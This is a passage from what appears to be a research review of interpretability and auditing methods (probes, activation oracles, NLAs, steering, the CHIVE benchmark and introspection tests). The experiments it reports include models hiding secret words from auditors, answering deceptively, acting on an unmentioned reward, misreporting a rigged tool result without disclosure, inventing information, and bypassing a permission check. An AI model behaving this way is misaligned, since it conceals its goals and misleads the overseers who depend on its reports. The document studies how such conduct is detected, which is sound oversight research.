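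Later researchers criticised the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags are unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but its random tag is the same in every sentence, so a probe does best by pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random task dropped substantially when the probes read an untrained model. The control score depends on the model's representations as well as the probe's capacity to memorise, so selectivity can't cleanly separate the two.

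Researchers still use control tasks, alongside other checks. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, ran them on probes that read activations from a model's written reasoning. The probes had to predict whether patching an activation into a second run, in which the model answers immediately, would produce the right answer. Activations from the same chain of reasoning resemble each other, so the researchers tested each probe only on chains it had not been trained on. The average AUC was still 0.84 for a Llama model and 0.80 for a Qwen model.

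Careless splits can inflate a probe's score. One of Dingeto's controls scored each probe against an activation that was meant to come from a different document, so the probe should have done no better than chance. It scored well above chance because the control paired neighbouring rows of the dataset, which often came from the same document. Pairing rows half the dataset apart fixed the problem.

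### Present but not used

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from BERT, an early model that predicts words from their context, to test whether the model used it. They trained a linear classifier to read a property from BERT's final vectors, deleted the directions the classifier relied on, and trained another classifier on what remained. They repeated this until a new classifier could do no better than always guessing the most common label, then passed the edited vectors to BERT's output layer.

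Deleting many directions does damage regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletions, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly, a high figure because these words were visible in its input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words correct after removing the property | Words correct after removing random directions |
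|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe can tell where phrases start, but removing that information doesn't hurt BERT's predictions. BERT may have used it in an earlier layer. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removal, but with so few properties, they could have detected only a very strong one.

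Later work kept the idea but replaced the removal method. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment for three properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property for two of the three, so the method gave no evidence that BERT used either. It had to delete hundreds of directions from vectors of 768 numbers, which also destroyed much other information.

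Two newer methods delete only about one direction per label. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used them to remove detailed part-of-speech information, BERT still predicted 65% or 71% of the words correctly, depending on the method, compared with 94% after random removal. BERT seems to use parts of speech, but much less than the original 12.3% accuracy suggested.

More recent models also contain information they don't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines tiny models that process nested brackets. Probes could recover how deeply nested the current position was, but removing that information had almost no effect. The models did rely on information about which bracket to close next, and they failed when the researchers blocked the attention link that supplied it.

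Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B while the model was under instructions to answer deceptively about whether statements were true. They split the activations into sparse-autoencoder features and found that only about 12% of the features that best matched the probe were also among those that most affected the model's answer. Removing these shared features changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features. The gap was smaller (12% versus 8.5%) when they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half.

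### An oracle that can't name its own secret word

Information can also be present without being reported, as with the secret words in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. Tobias Bersia and Tatiana Gaintseva studied what happens when an auditor trains an oracle on the same model that is hiding something. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, each to keep one of five words secret (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). "Cooperative" copies gave clues without using the word, and "strict" copies refused requests to reveal it. They trained half of the copies only on this game and the other half on an equal mix of the game and ordinary chat.

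They then trained one oracle on activations from the original Qwen3-8B and others on activations from the fine-tuned copies, using the same training procedure and questions each time. To test an oracle, they gave it layer-18 activations from a target's reply and asked, "What is the secret word in this text?" In four conditions, the target gave a hint, responded to a demand for the word, thought about the word without revealing it, or answered an unrelated question. In a fifth, the researchers supplied a neutral reply such as "Okay, got it."

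For cooperative targets trained only on the game, the table adds close associates to the exact-word results given earlier. The figures are averages over the words and conditions.

| Oracle trained on | Names the exact word | Names the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

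Strict targets were harder for every oracle, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

Another test used a target with two secret words, leaf and moon. While this target was giving hints, the leaf oracle gave "leaf" a probability of 0.011 and the moon oracle gave it 0.069. For "moon", the leaf oracle gave 0.239 and the moon oracle 0.143. Each oracle was worse than the other at reading the word from its own training, even though both received the same activations.

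Bersia and Gaintseva used probes to find where the information was lost. Probes on the targets' activations identified the secret word more than 98% of the time, even when the target was answering a question such as "What is 15 times 27?" The researchers then recorded the oracles' activations as the oracles wrote their answers, and trained probes on them to tell which of the five words the target was hiding. For hints, these probes were about 93% accurate in layers near the end of every fine-tuned oracle, compared with 20% for guessing.

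That figure covers all five words, which were equally common. Even if all of a probe's errors were on the oracle's own word, it still detected that word at least 65% of the time. With the neutral replies, the probes were 100% accurate, so they detected the oracle's word every time.

The oracles' output layers gave a different result. Bersia and Gaintseva applied the output layer to activations near the end of each oracle. In the original model's oracle, the secret word typically ranked third or better for hints from cooperative targets. In the oracles trained on a model with the same word, it ranked from 97th (for "book") to 8,788th (for "leaf").

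The probe results have an important weakness because the same fine-tuned models supplied both the training and the test examples. A probe may therefore have learned to recognise the model instead of its secret word, as Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge for the probes on the targets. With only four models per word, those probes could learn the quirks of each one. The probes inside the oracles had only two models per word. They also read activations from the oracle's written answer, so if the leaf oracle regularly wrote "tree" for leaf models, a probe could succeed by detecting "tree".

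Some of the evidence avoids this problem. Bersia and Gaintseva report that probes trained on one type of target model, such as cooperative ones, also worked well on other types, even though these were separate models. The original model's oracle is stronger evidence that the targets' activations contain the word, because it named the word without being trained on any of the fine-tuned models.

The last experiment located the failure within the oracle. Each oracle is the original Qwen3-8B with trained adjustments at all 36 layers. Bersia and Gaintseva removed the adjustments from six layers at a time and measured the probability the oracle gave its own secret word, using 20 hints per word. In the table, 1 means no change from the intact oracle, and the ranges cover the five oracles.

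| Layers without adjustments | Relative probability of the secret word |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.00 |
| 6–11 | 0.54–0.69 |
| 12–17 | 1.17–2.71 |
| 18–23 | 1.53–2.97 |
| 24–29 | 1.06–1.45 |
| 30–35 | 0.77–1.07 |

Removing the adjustments from layers 18–23 helped most consistently. For "wave", it raised the probability from 0.126 to about 0.37. This fits the output-layer results, in which the word's rank began to fall behind around the middle-to-late layers and dropped sharply towards the end. But the researchers tested the removal only on each oracle's own word, so we can't rule out that it makes any secret word more likely.

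An auditor couldn't rely on the oracle's uncertainty as a warning. When the moon oracle read neutral replies from a moon model, it gave its top guess an average probability of 0.85 and "moon" almost none. A probe might have caught the omission, but only if the auditor already had "moon" as a candidate and had models with known words to train the probe on. The study covers one small base model and five artificial secrets, so it's unclear whether oracles would develop similar blind spots for something like a concealed goal.

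### Training the target to stay readable

Probes can't check details that have faded from the activation. Dingeto's method, RECAP, trains the target model itself to keep chosen content readable. It attaches small linear classifiers, called heads, to one layer during training. The heads predict chosen facts about the text, and the model learns to minimise

total loss = L_LM + w · L_head

L_LM is the usual error in predicting the next word, L_head is the error of the heads, and w sets how much L_head counts. Training changes the target's own weights to reduce both errors. The target could learn to encode information in a way that only its heads can decode, so Dingeto measures the results with new probes trained afterwards.

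Dingeto tried this on small models trained on template stories, and also on Pythia-160M, where the facts included which words from a set had appeared in the recent text. The drop in performance is measured as the increase in L_LM, in nats.

| Target | Chosen content | Cost in nats | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story models | Details of the story | 0.001 | 100% accuracy |
| Pythia-160M | 64 words | 0.010 | AUC 0.97–0.99 |
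| Pythia-160M | 512 words | 0.14–0.20 | AUC 0.97–0.99 |

Without RECAP, probes on Pythia reached an AUC of 0.77–0.80. A loss increase of 0.010 nats, which Dingeto couldn't distinguish from zero, raises the model's perplexity (a standard measure of its uncertainty about the next word) by about 1%. For 512 words, perplexity rises by 15–22%, which is substantial.

The first attempt with 512 words failed. Most of the words are absent from any given passage, so the heads achieved a low error by always predicting "absent", and new probes could recover no extra information. Dingeto fixed this by giving more weight to the rare cases where a word is present.

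New NLAs trained on the altered story models described the chosen details almost perfectly. The improvement on Pythia was partial. The NLA's claims that a word was in the recent text were right 44% of the time with RECAP and 6% without. A probe that found the same share of the words was right about 80% of the time, which means the descriptions still left out much of the information in the activation.

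The probe is therefore more reliable than the NLA, and Dingeto used it to check the NLA's claims. With RECAP, the probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for a probe on the ordinary model. The probe was also more reliable than the reconstruction score when Dingeto falsified the descriptions.

This kind of check can only catch errors when the probes are confident enough. In the tests on story models, the monitor flagged a claim only if a probe was more than 90% confident of a different answer. On an ordinary model, all 27 of its flags were correct, but the NLA had made 733 false claims about details that the activation could have held, and the probes were too unsure to judge most of them. With RECAP, the probes could judge every such claim, but the NLA no longer made any false ones, so this test didn't show how well the monitor catches errors.

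RECAP protects only content that someone chose before training. On Pythia, for words outside the chosen 64, the probe separated true claims from false ones no better than it did on the ordinary model (AUC 0.66 to 0.70). Developers could use the method for properties they already worry about and can label, but it wouldn't help an auditor find a secret that nobody anticipated.

The training also has to continue for as long as the model keeps learning. When Dingeto removed the heads and kept training Pythia, a new probe's accuracy at identifying a word from 64 options fell from 99% to 32% within 250 steps. Using the heads on every tenth step kept it at about 89%. Existing probes can also go out of date even when the information survives. In other runs, their accuracy fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps, though a linear correction fitted without labels restored it.

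RECAP also does not make the model use the content it keeps readable. Dingeto found that patching the activation at the layer with the heads barely changed the model's behaviour.

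## Whether the described content drives behaviour

Alice's nationality may be present in an activation without affecting what the model writes next, as in the earlier example where she closes the door and sits down. To find out whether a described item affects the output, a researcher has to change something inside the model or in the prompt and check whether the behaviour changes as the description implies.

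### Labels for single neurons

Neuron labels are the simplest case because each is a short claim about one neuron's activation. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined labels that GPT-4 had written for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each label had a score for how well it predicted its neuron's activity on ten excerpts, and the researchers randomly sampled 300 neurons from the best-scoring 0.6%.

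The researchers first checked when the neurons fire. A language model listed 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and checked whether the label covered them. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the words that fit their labels, and the labels covered 50% of the words on which the neurons fired. A neuron labelled "days of the week" didn't fire on days unless they followed the word "on", and it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". The original scores didn't reflect errors like these because ten excerpts seldom include a case where the label is too broad.

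Even a label that is right about when a neuron fires may describe something the model doesn't use. Huang and colleagues therefore also changed the neurons' values, using tasks that GPT-2 XL always gets right and that depend on the labelled concept. If the label is "years", the prompt could be "The year after 2023 is", which the model should complete with 2024. The researcher runs the model on "The year after 2000 is", copies the neuron's value, and puts it into the run on 2023. If the neuron supplies the year, the answer should become 2001. With b for the prompt being answered, s for the prompt that supplies the value, and a for the neuron, the condition is

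answer to b, with a set to its value on s = answer to s

The real tasks included converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital, with 256 pairs of prompts for each. The researchers found no single neuron that could change an answer this way, so they swapped groups of neurons. They ranked the neurons in a layer by their label scores for the concept and swapped the top 1%, then 6%, and so on up to the whole layer.

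On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels changed the answers about as often as randomly chosen ones. Choosing neurons by labels about numbers worked better than choosing at random, but far worse than simply choosing the neurons whose activity tracked the concept most closely. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons on that measure produced 80% of the layer's effect.

So some neurons did affect the model's behaviour, but the labels mostly failed to identify them. The alternative method had an advantage because it chose neurons by their activity on the test sentences. The model may also spread a concept over hundreds of neurons, in which case even a perfect label for one of them would fail this test.

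### Labels for what a feature does

Standard labelling pipelines use only the texts that activate a neuron or feature, so their labels can miss its effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on text about business competition but makes the model write about war when amplified. Its role makes sense only when the two are combined, in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a feature that promotes words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs.

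Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each label by amplifying its feature while the model continued openings such as "I think", and doing the same with two random features. A judge model had to pick the set of texts that matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For residual-stream features in Gemma-2 2B, the judge was right 49% of the time with labels written from texts that activated the feature. It was right 57% of the time with labels written from the words that the feature's direction favours in the output layer, and 55% with labels written from the words that gained or lost most under amplification. Labels based on both inputs and outputs did better than labels based on only one.

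Ordinary labels score 49% on this test, which is above chance, whereas Huang and colleagues found almost no effect. This may be partly because the test is easier to pass. It holds a feature at a high value on every token, which shows what the feature can do to the output. Huang and colleagues inserted values that the neurons take on other prompts, which comes closer to showing what the neurons do in normal use.

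The result can also depend on how strongly a feature is amplified. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in a small Qwen model that was labelled as an AI's disclaimer about itself. The model normally gave the disclaimer in 87.5% of its replies to questions about its identity. When they amplified the feature strongly, the disclaimers disappeared. At half that strength, the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those replies were fully coherent. The label was accurate about when the feature fires, but it didn't predict either effect. They searched the 50 top-ranked features and found no other that switched the model's behaviour as cleanly. That doesn't show that such features are rare, because the Qwen model's text had already degenerated by the time steering was strong enough to change its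 style.

Some labels predict effects well. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept only features that also scored well on a measure of influence over the output. Steering with these features brought the tagged topic into the text almost as well as fine-tuning did, though not as well as asking for it in the prompt. Because the method discards features with little influence, the result gives little evidence of how well a typical label predicts effects.

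### Editing a description and steering with the difference

An NLA's description covers a whole activation, so there is no single neuron or feature to change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead use the reconstructor R to turn an edit in English into a change in the activation. They start with the description z of an activation h, rewrite part of it to get z′, and rebuild a vector from each version. The difference is the steering direction:

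Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

They add it to the target's activation at the same token and layer, scaled to a fraction α of the activation's length:

h ← h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The subtraction removes any reconstruction error that the two rebuilt vectors share, so R doesn't have to be very accurate. But the formula keeps only the direction of Δ, so a tiny difference between the two vectors is scaled to the same size as a large one. In Denamganaï's test of another NLA, changing one word moved the rebuilt vector by about 1.6 degrees, or roughly 3% of its length. Steering with such a difference at α = 0.5 would magnify it almost twentyfold.

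Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tested this on a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended the next line with "rabbit". The NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had started the second line. This mention alone is weak evidence of planning, because anyone who reads about a carrot and needs a rhyme for "grab it" can guess the word. The researchers therefore changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description, and steered the model at the line break only.

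When α was 0.5 or more, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One steered line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The researchers counted only about half of the attempts as successful, and some of the output was odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

In a stricter version of the experiment, the researchers replaced the whole activation with the vector rebuilt from the edited description, scaled to the original length, instead of adding a push. This had no effect on Opus's rhyme. The plan may sit mainly in other layers or be spread over several tokens, or R may have rebuilt it too poorly to change the rhyme. Pushing the activation towards "mouse" could change the rhyme, but the description of this one activation doesn't fully explain why Opus normally writes "rabbit". The replacement did work consistently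 on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained on the layer where earlier research had located that model's rhyme planning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out another weakness in their rhyme experiment. The edited description uses the word "mouse" repeatedly, so the steering vector may simply make that word more likely, even if the model had no plan for the vector to change.

### From reward to penalty

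The next experiment avoids this problem because the edited words don't name the expected output. The user asks Opus for a random odd number, while the system prompt contains a line of code that rewards even numbers. Opus always gives an odd number without that line, but almost always gives an even one, such as 42, when the line is present. It never mentions the reward for even numbers, but that reward does appear in NLA descriptions of its activations.

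The researchers took descriptions from the end of the reward code and changed "reward" to "penalty", so that "even is rewarded" became "even is penalized". They averaged the steering vectors from five descriptions, added the result at that one token, and repeated the procedure ten times. Odd answers increased more than they did with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

This is stronger evidence than the rhyme. There is no obvious reason why a vector that merely promoted the word "penalty" would turn 42 into 43. The natural explanation is that the model uses information about the reward to choose its number, and that the edit changed this information.

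However, a random vector is a weak control. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features at once, the model filled recipes and other unrelated text with placeholder words in 7 of 72 outputs. Random vectors that distorted the activations equally did this in only 6 of 2,400. Directions that a model uses can therefore have large side effects that random directions lack, and a vector built by R is much more likely than a random one to lie along such directions.

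A better control would make the same edit to descriptions from unrelated prompts, such as a text about staff bonuses. If the resulting vectors also produced odd numbers, the effect would come from a general idea of punishment rather than from what Opus had represented about even numbers. This control matters because, in the check on competition mathematics, vectors from other problems corrected Gemma's answers almost as often as the problem's own vector.

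The edit may also have erased the reward instead of reversing it. Opus gives odd numbers when no reward exists, so any vector that obscured the information about the reward would have the same result. Having the user ask for any number would distinguish the two explanations. Opus should return to its usual mix of odd and even numbers if the edit erased the reward, but favour odd numbers more than usual if the edit made it treat even numbers as penalized.

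Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that small changes to the prompt or reward size affect how often Opus gives even numbers, and that the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public API.

### A tool result that the model ignored

Researchers can also check a causal explanation without steering. During the audit of Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

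The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 while reading the problem and later relied on that answer instead of the tool's. The researchers compared this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributes to an output. Features for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem, before the tool returned a result. Both the earlier result and the tool's result contributed to the answer Opus wrote, but the earlier one contributed more.

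The graph is useful confirmation because it doesn't depend on the NLA, but it is an estimate and relies on feature labels. A direct test would be to suppress the "ends with 91" features and see whether Opus then reports 492.

The descriptions also referred to deception, which would matter much more to an auditor than mental arithmetic. They did so only at the token where Opus gave the misreported answer, so the researchers interpret these references as Opus registering the mismatch, not planning to deceive. The timing supports this interpretation, but the attribution graph provides no evidence about it, because the graph shows where the number came from and not why Opus failed to mention the conflict.

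An auditor might not have needed the NLA to think of this explanation. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked each for its five most likely causes. Both put the precomputed answer first in all ten attempts. The models also guessed the causes of three other behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated with NLAs. For the English message that got a Russian reply, one model listed faulty training data among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and the other did so in six of ten. If plausible causes are this easy to list, a tool would be most useful for identifying the right one.

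### Predicting which prompt edits matter

The same researchers built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a large test of whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. All four researchers had earlier helped to develop activation oracles, NLAs or both.

One example is a mistake by Gemma 3 27B. A user's program contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". Gemma said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although it can return anything up to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the parameters were named "a" and "b" instead, it made the mistake in 1 of 30, so the original names were misleading it.

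CHIVE finds such cases automatically:

1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time.
3. An agent edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A judge model checks how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

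The test items come from the measured results, not from the agent's explanation. Each item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible because the agent had thought those edits worth trying. After removing vague, unreproducible and confounded cases, Karvonen and colleagues had 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

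A predictor model then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also call an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. It could query the oracle about any part of the conversation, or choose up to 32 tokens per call for the NLA or sparse autoencoder. It could not edit the prompt or steer the target, since that would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The table gives the AUC for the claims about Gemma.

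| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B either. Allowing more calls or tokens made no clear difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool.

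The tools' output affected the predictors' verdicts. With the NLA, Opus changed its verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly to say that the edit wouldn't matter. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, so the NLA didn't make it better at telling the two apart.

A plausible description can suggest the wrong cause for a model's behaviour. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers on Twitch set but didn't name a channel. Gemma called a tool with the channel name "xqc", which belongs to a famous streamer. The NLA's descriptions at that name often referred to examples of famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had thought of one. But "xqc" was also the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt, and when the researchers changed that setting, Gemma stopped using the name. Gemma may well have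 represented xqc as a famous streamer, but it had copied the name from the default.

The NLA helped the predictor in a case about decompiled code, which is code that a program has reconstructed from a finished application. Gemma wrongly explained one expression as a trick to prevent compiler optimization. The NLA's descriptions kept repeating that phrase and never mentioned decompilation, so the predictor correctly inferred that Gemma would make the same mistake when shown the expression without the surrounding code.

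Such successes require the predictor to infer the cause, because the descriptions hardly ever include one. Among 479 true claims about Gemma, the NLA's output explicitly linked the edited part of the prompt to the behaviour in only 3. Vaguer clues to a link appeared for 47% of true claims, but also for 30% of false ones. Adding these clues to predictions made from the conversation alone changed the AUC by only 0.001.

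### Whether a hint caused a mistake

Bazzani and Mossing tested a narrower causal question, whether NLA descriptions reveal why Qwen3-8B got a multiple-choice question wrong. In the experiment, a black square marks the right option in 30 questions and then a wrong option in the last one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar set-up to test whether descriptions report which kind of option the square marks, a fact about the text rather than about why the model answered as it did.

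Qwen's mistakes were sorted by running the last question five times with the hint and five times without it. The hint counted as the cause if Qwen chose the marked option with the hint and the right one without it. It counted as making no difference if Qwen gave the same wrong answer with and without it. Only questions with consistent answers stayed in the test, which left 438 mistakes of each kind, matched for difficulty. Opus 4.8 then read the NLA's description of the activation at the last square, along with 48 labelled examples, and estimated the probability that the hint had caused the mistake.

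Performance levelled off early in NLA training. It also didn't benefit from any of the changes that made the NLA better at most other tasks, such as giving it 28 layers instead of one or adding a summary of the earlier activations. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what Qwen would have done without the hint, and that the basic NLA already reports whatever there is.

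The choice of token may contribute to this. If the square marks the first option, Qwen hasn't yet processed the others at that point, and whether it follows the hint may depend on how plausible it rates them. Reading activations just before the answer would be a fairer test of what Qwen represents about its own choice.

### Weak tools or missing information

A single activation probably reveals little about counterfactuals, because it records only one step in processing one prompt. How the model would respond to a different prompt depends on its weights and on text that wasn't in the original prompt. Even a perfect description of Gemma's state at "xqc" might not reveal whether Gemma would still have chosen that name without the default setting. Karvonen and colleagues say that answering such questions may require access to the model's weights or to the connections between its parts.

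Activations can hold some information about which edits to a prompt would change the model's answer. If a model barely registers part of the prompt, editing that part is less likely to matter, and if two answers are almost tied, a small edit is more likely to tip the balance. Current tools may fail to report this information because of how they are trained. Oracles learn to answer questions about text and NLAs learn to help rebuild an activation, and neither task rewards identifying causes. Bazzani and Mossing's improved NLAs were all still trained mainly on reconstruction, so their lack of progress could mean either that activations hold too little of this information or that the training doesn't teach NLAs to report it.

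The conversation may also contain most of the information that anyone could use to predict the result. Some edits may have effects that nobody can predict without trying them, so the highest achievable score on CHIVE is unknown. An AUC of 0.81 leaves room for improvement, but possibly less than the gap between 0.81 and a perfect 1.0.

These limits don't rule out using the explanation tools to detect what a model represents. In another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, a broken tool made a task impossible, and Qwen invented the missing information without admitting it. The NLA sometimes described the invented text with phrases such as "mock license records", while only about 1% of its descriptions of honest transcripts gave a similar signal. An auditor would want to know that Qwen had invented information, even if the description didn't explain why.

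In a blog post about CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues note that audit reports often make this kind of claim, for example that a model saw bypassing a permission check as legitimate. They point out that such a claim is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it not seen the bypass as legitimate, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating such claims as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also acknowledge that most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple mistakes and odd choices, and that activations may represent more sophisticated behaviour, such as fooling a grader, more clearly.

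CHIVE's own data could help show whether the tools or the activations are at fault. A researcher could train a small classifier to predict the measured result of each proposed edit from a description of the edit and the target's activations. For comparison, the researcher could train the same kind of classifier on another model's activations from the same conversations. If the target's activations gave better predictions on new conversations, they would contain useful information that current verbalizers leave out. If they didn't, better verbalizers would be unlikely to help, at least at the layers and tokens the classifier used.

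## Models explaining their own internals

When the target model explains itself, no second model can add its own knowledge. If the target answers that Alice is Canadian, it got the fact from its own weights, from the text or by guessing. But it can still give a convincing explanation without using the internal state in question. It can draw conclusions about itself from the whole conversation, including everything it has written, as any reader could. It has also learned from its training data how people explain their decisions and how language models work. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer because its training taught it to, not because it inspected its own architecture.

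Lindsey therefore requires the description to be accurate and to change when the internal state changes. The state must not influence the description through text the model has already written. The model must also have registered the state before describing it, though Lindsey doesn't demonstrate this directly.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey looked for an injected concept in the target model's own reply, rather than in a verbalizer's description as in the NLA tests described earlier. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activation just before it replied to "Tell me about" that word, then subtracted the average activation for other words to get a vector for the word. In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked, "Do you detect an injected thought?" Lindsey added the vector at one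 layer, from just before this question to the end of the reply.

A trial counted as a success if the model replied coherently, said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models gave no false alarms, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%.

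The 20% figure is for the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and one of the two best injection strengths. The model usually didn't detect the injection when it was weaker, and when it was stronger, the concept dominated the reply. For example, injecting "vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Random vectors had to be much longer than the concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model reported only 9 of 100.

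### Why detection has to come first

In one trial with a later layer, the model denied any injection, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its normal mental state, noticed that this was odd, and changed its answer. Anyone reading the reply could have drawn the same conclusion, so once the concept has affected the text, a correct report doesn't show that the model used anything besides its own words.

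Even a model that names the concept immediately may not have detected the vector. The vector for "ocean" makes the word "ocean" more likely, so a model that has started to write "I am thinking about" may finish the sentence with that word. Answering "yes" is better evidence of detection because there is no obvious reason for an ocean vector to make "yes" more likely.

Lindsey tested two less obvious reasons the model might answer "yes" when asked whether it detects an injected concept. Injections might make the model agree with everything, but they didn't increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions that it normally answers "no". The model might also say "yes" to get a chance to talk about the concept. When the prompt invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, the detection rate was still 18% over 50 trials.

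Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, removed the vector before asking the question. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an earlier exchange with fixed wording, so the steering could not change its text. With a plain prompt, steering raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When they added a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, steering raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

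The injection also raised the probability of "yes" on some questions that weren't about injections. The increase was up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The document didn't help every model. It reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

A model can also use an internal state and then invent a reason for what it did. In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word such as "bread" into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread before that reply, Claude was more likely to accept the word as its own and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the concept afterwards did not have this effect.

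### What the model notices

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of its usable replies, and Llama 3.1 405B in 4.3% to 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, but there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%.

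The models were much worse at naming the concept, with success rates of at most 13.9% and 12.9%. Of Qwen's wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple." If Qwen had partial access to the concept, we would expect its wrong guesses to be related to the right answer.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying it. When they stopped steering Qwen at the end of the question, it detected injections almost as often as when steering continued, but for injections in the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct names also came later in the reply than wrong ones. With injections at layer 35, they appeared after about 43 words on average, compared with about 12. This suggests that continued steering often supplies the right word, in which case a correct name is poor evidence that the model has read its own state.

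Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report some contrary evidence. After they removed the vector, their model could often pick the injected concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine. A leftover tendency to write "death" wouldn't produce the right number. But the model never identified "cats" or "bread", and the researchers accept that a trace of the vector could guide the choice without the model recognising it as an injection.

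Some "yes" answers had nothing to do with the model's own state. At many layers, steering made Qwen as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. At one layer where it did distinguish the two, it still said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the effect is real at such layers.

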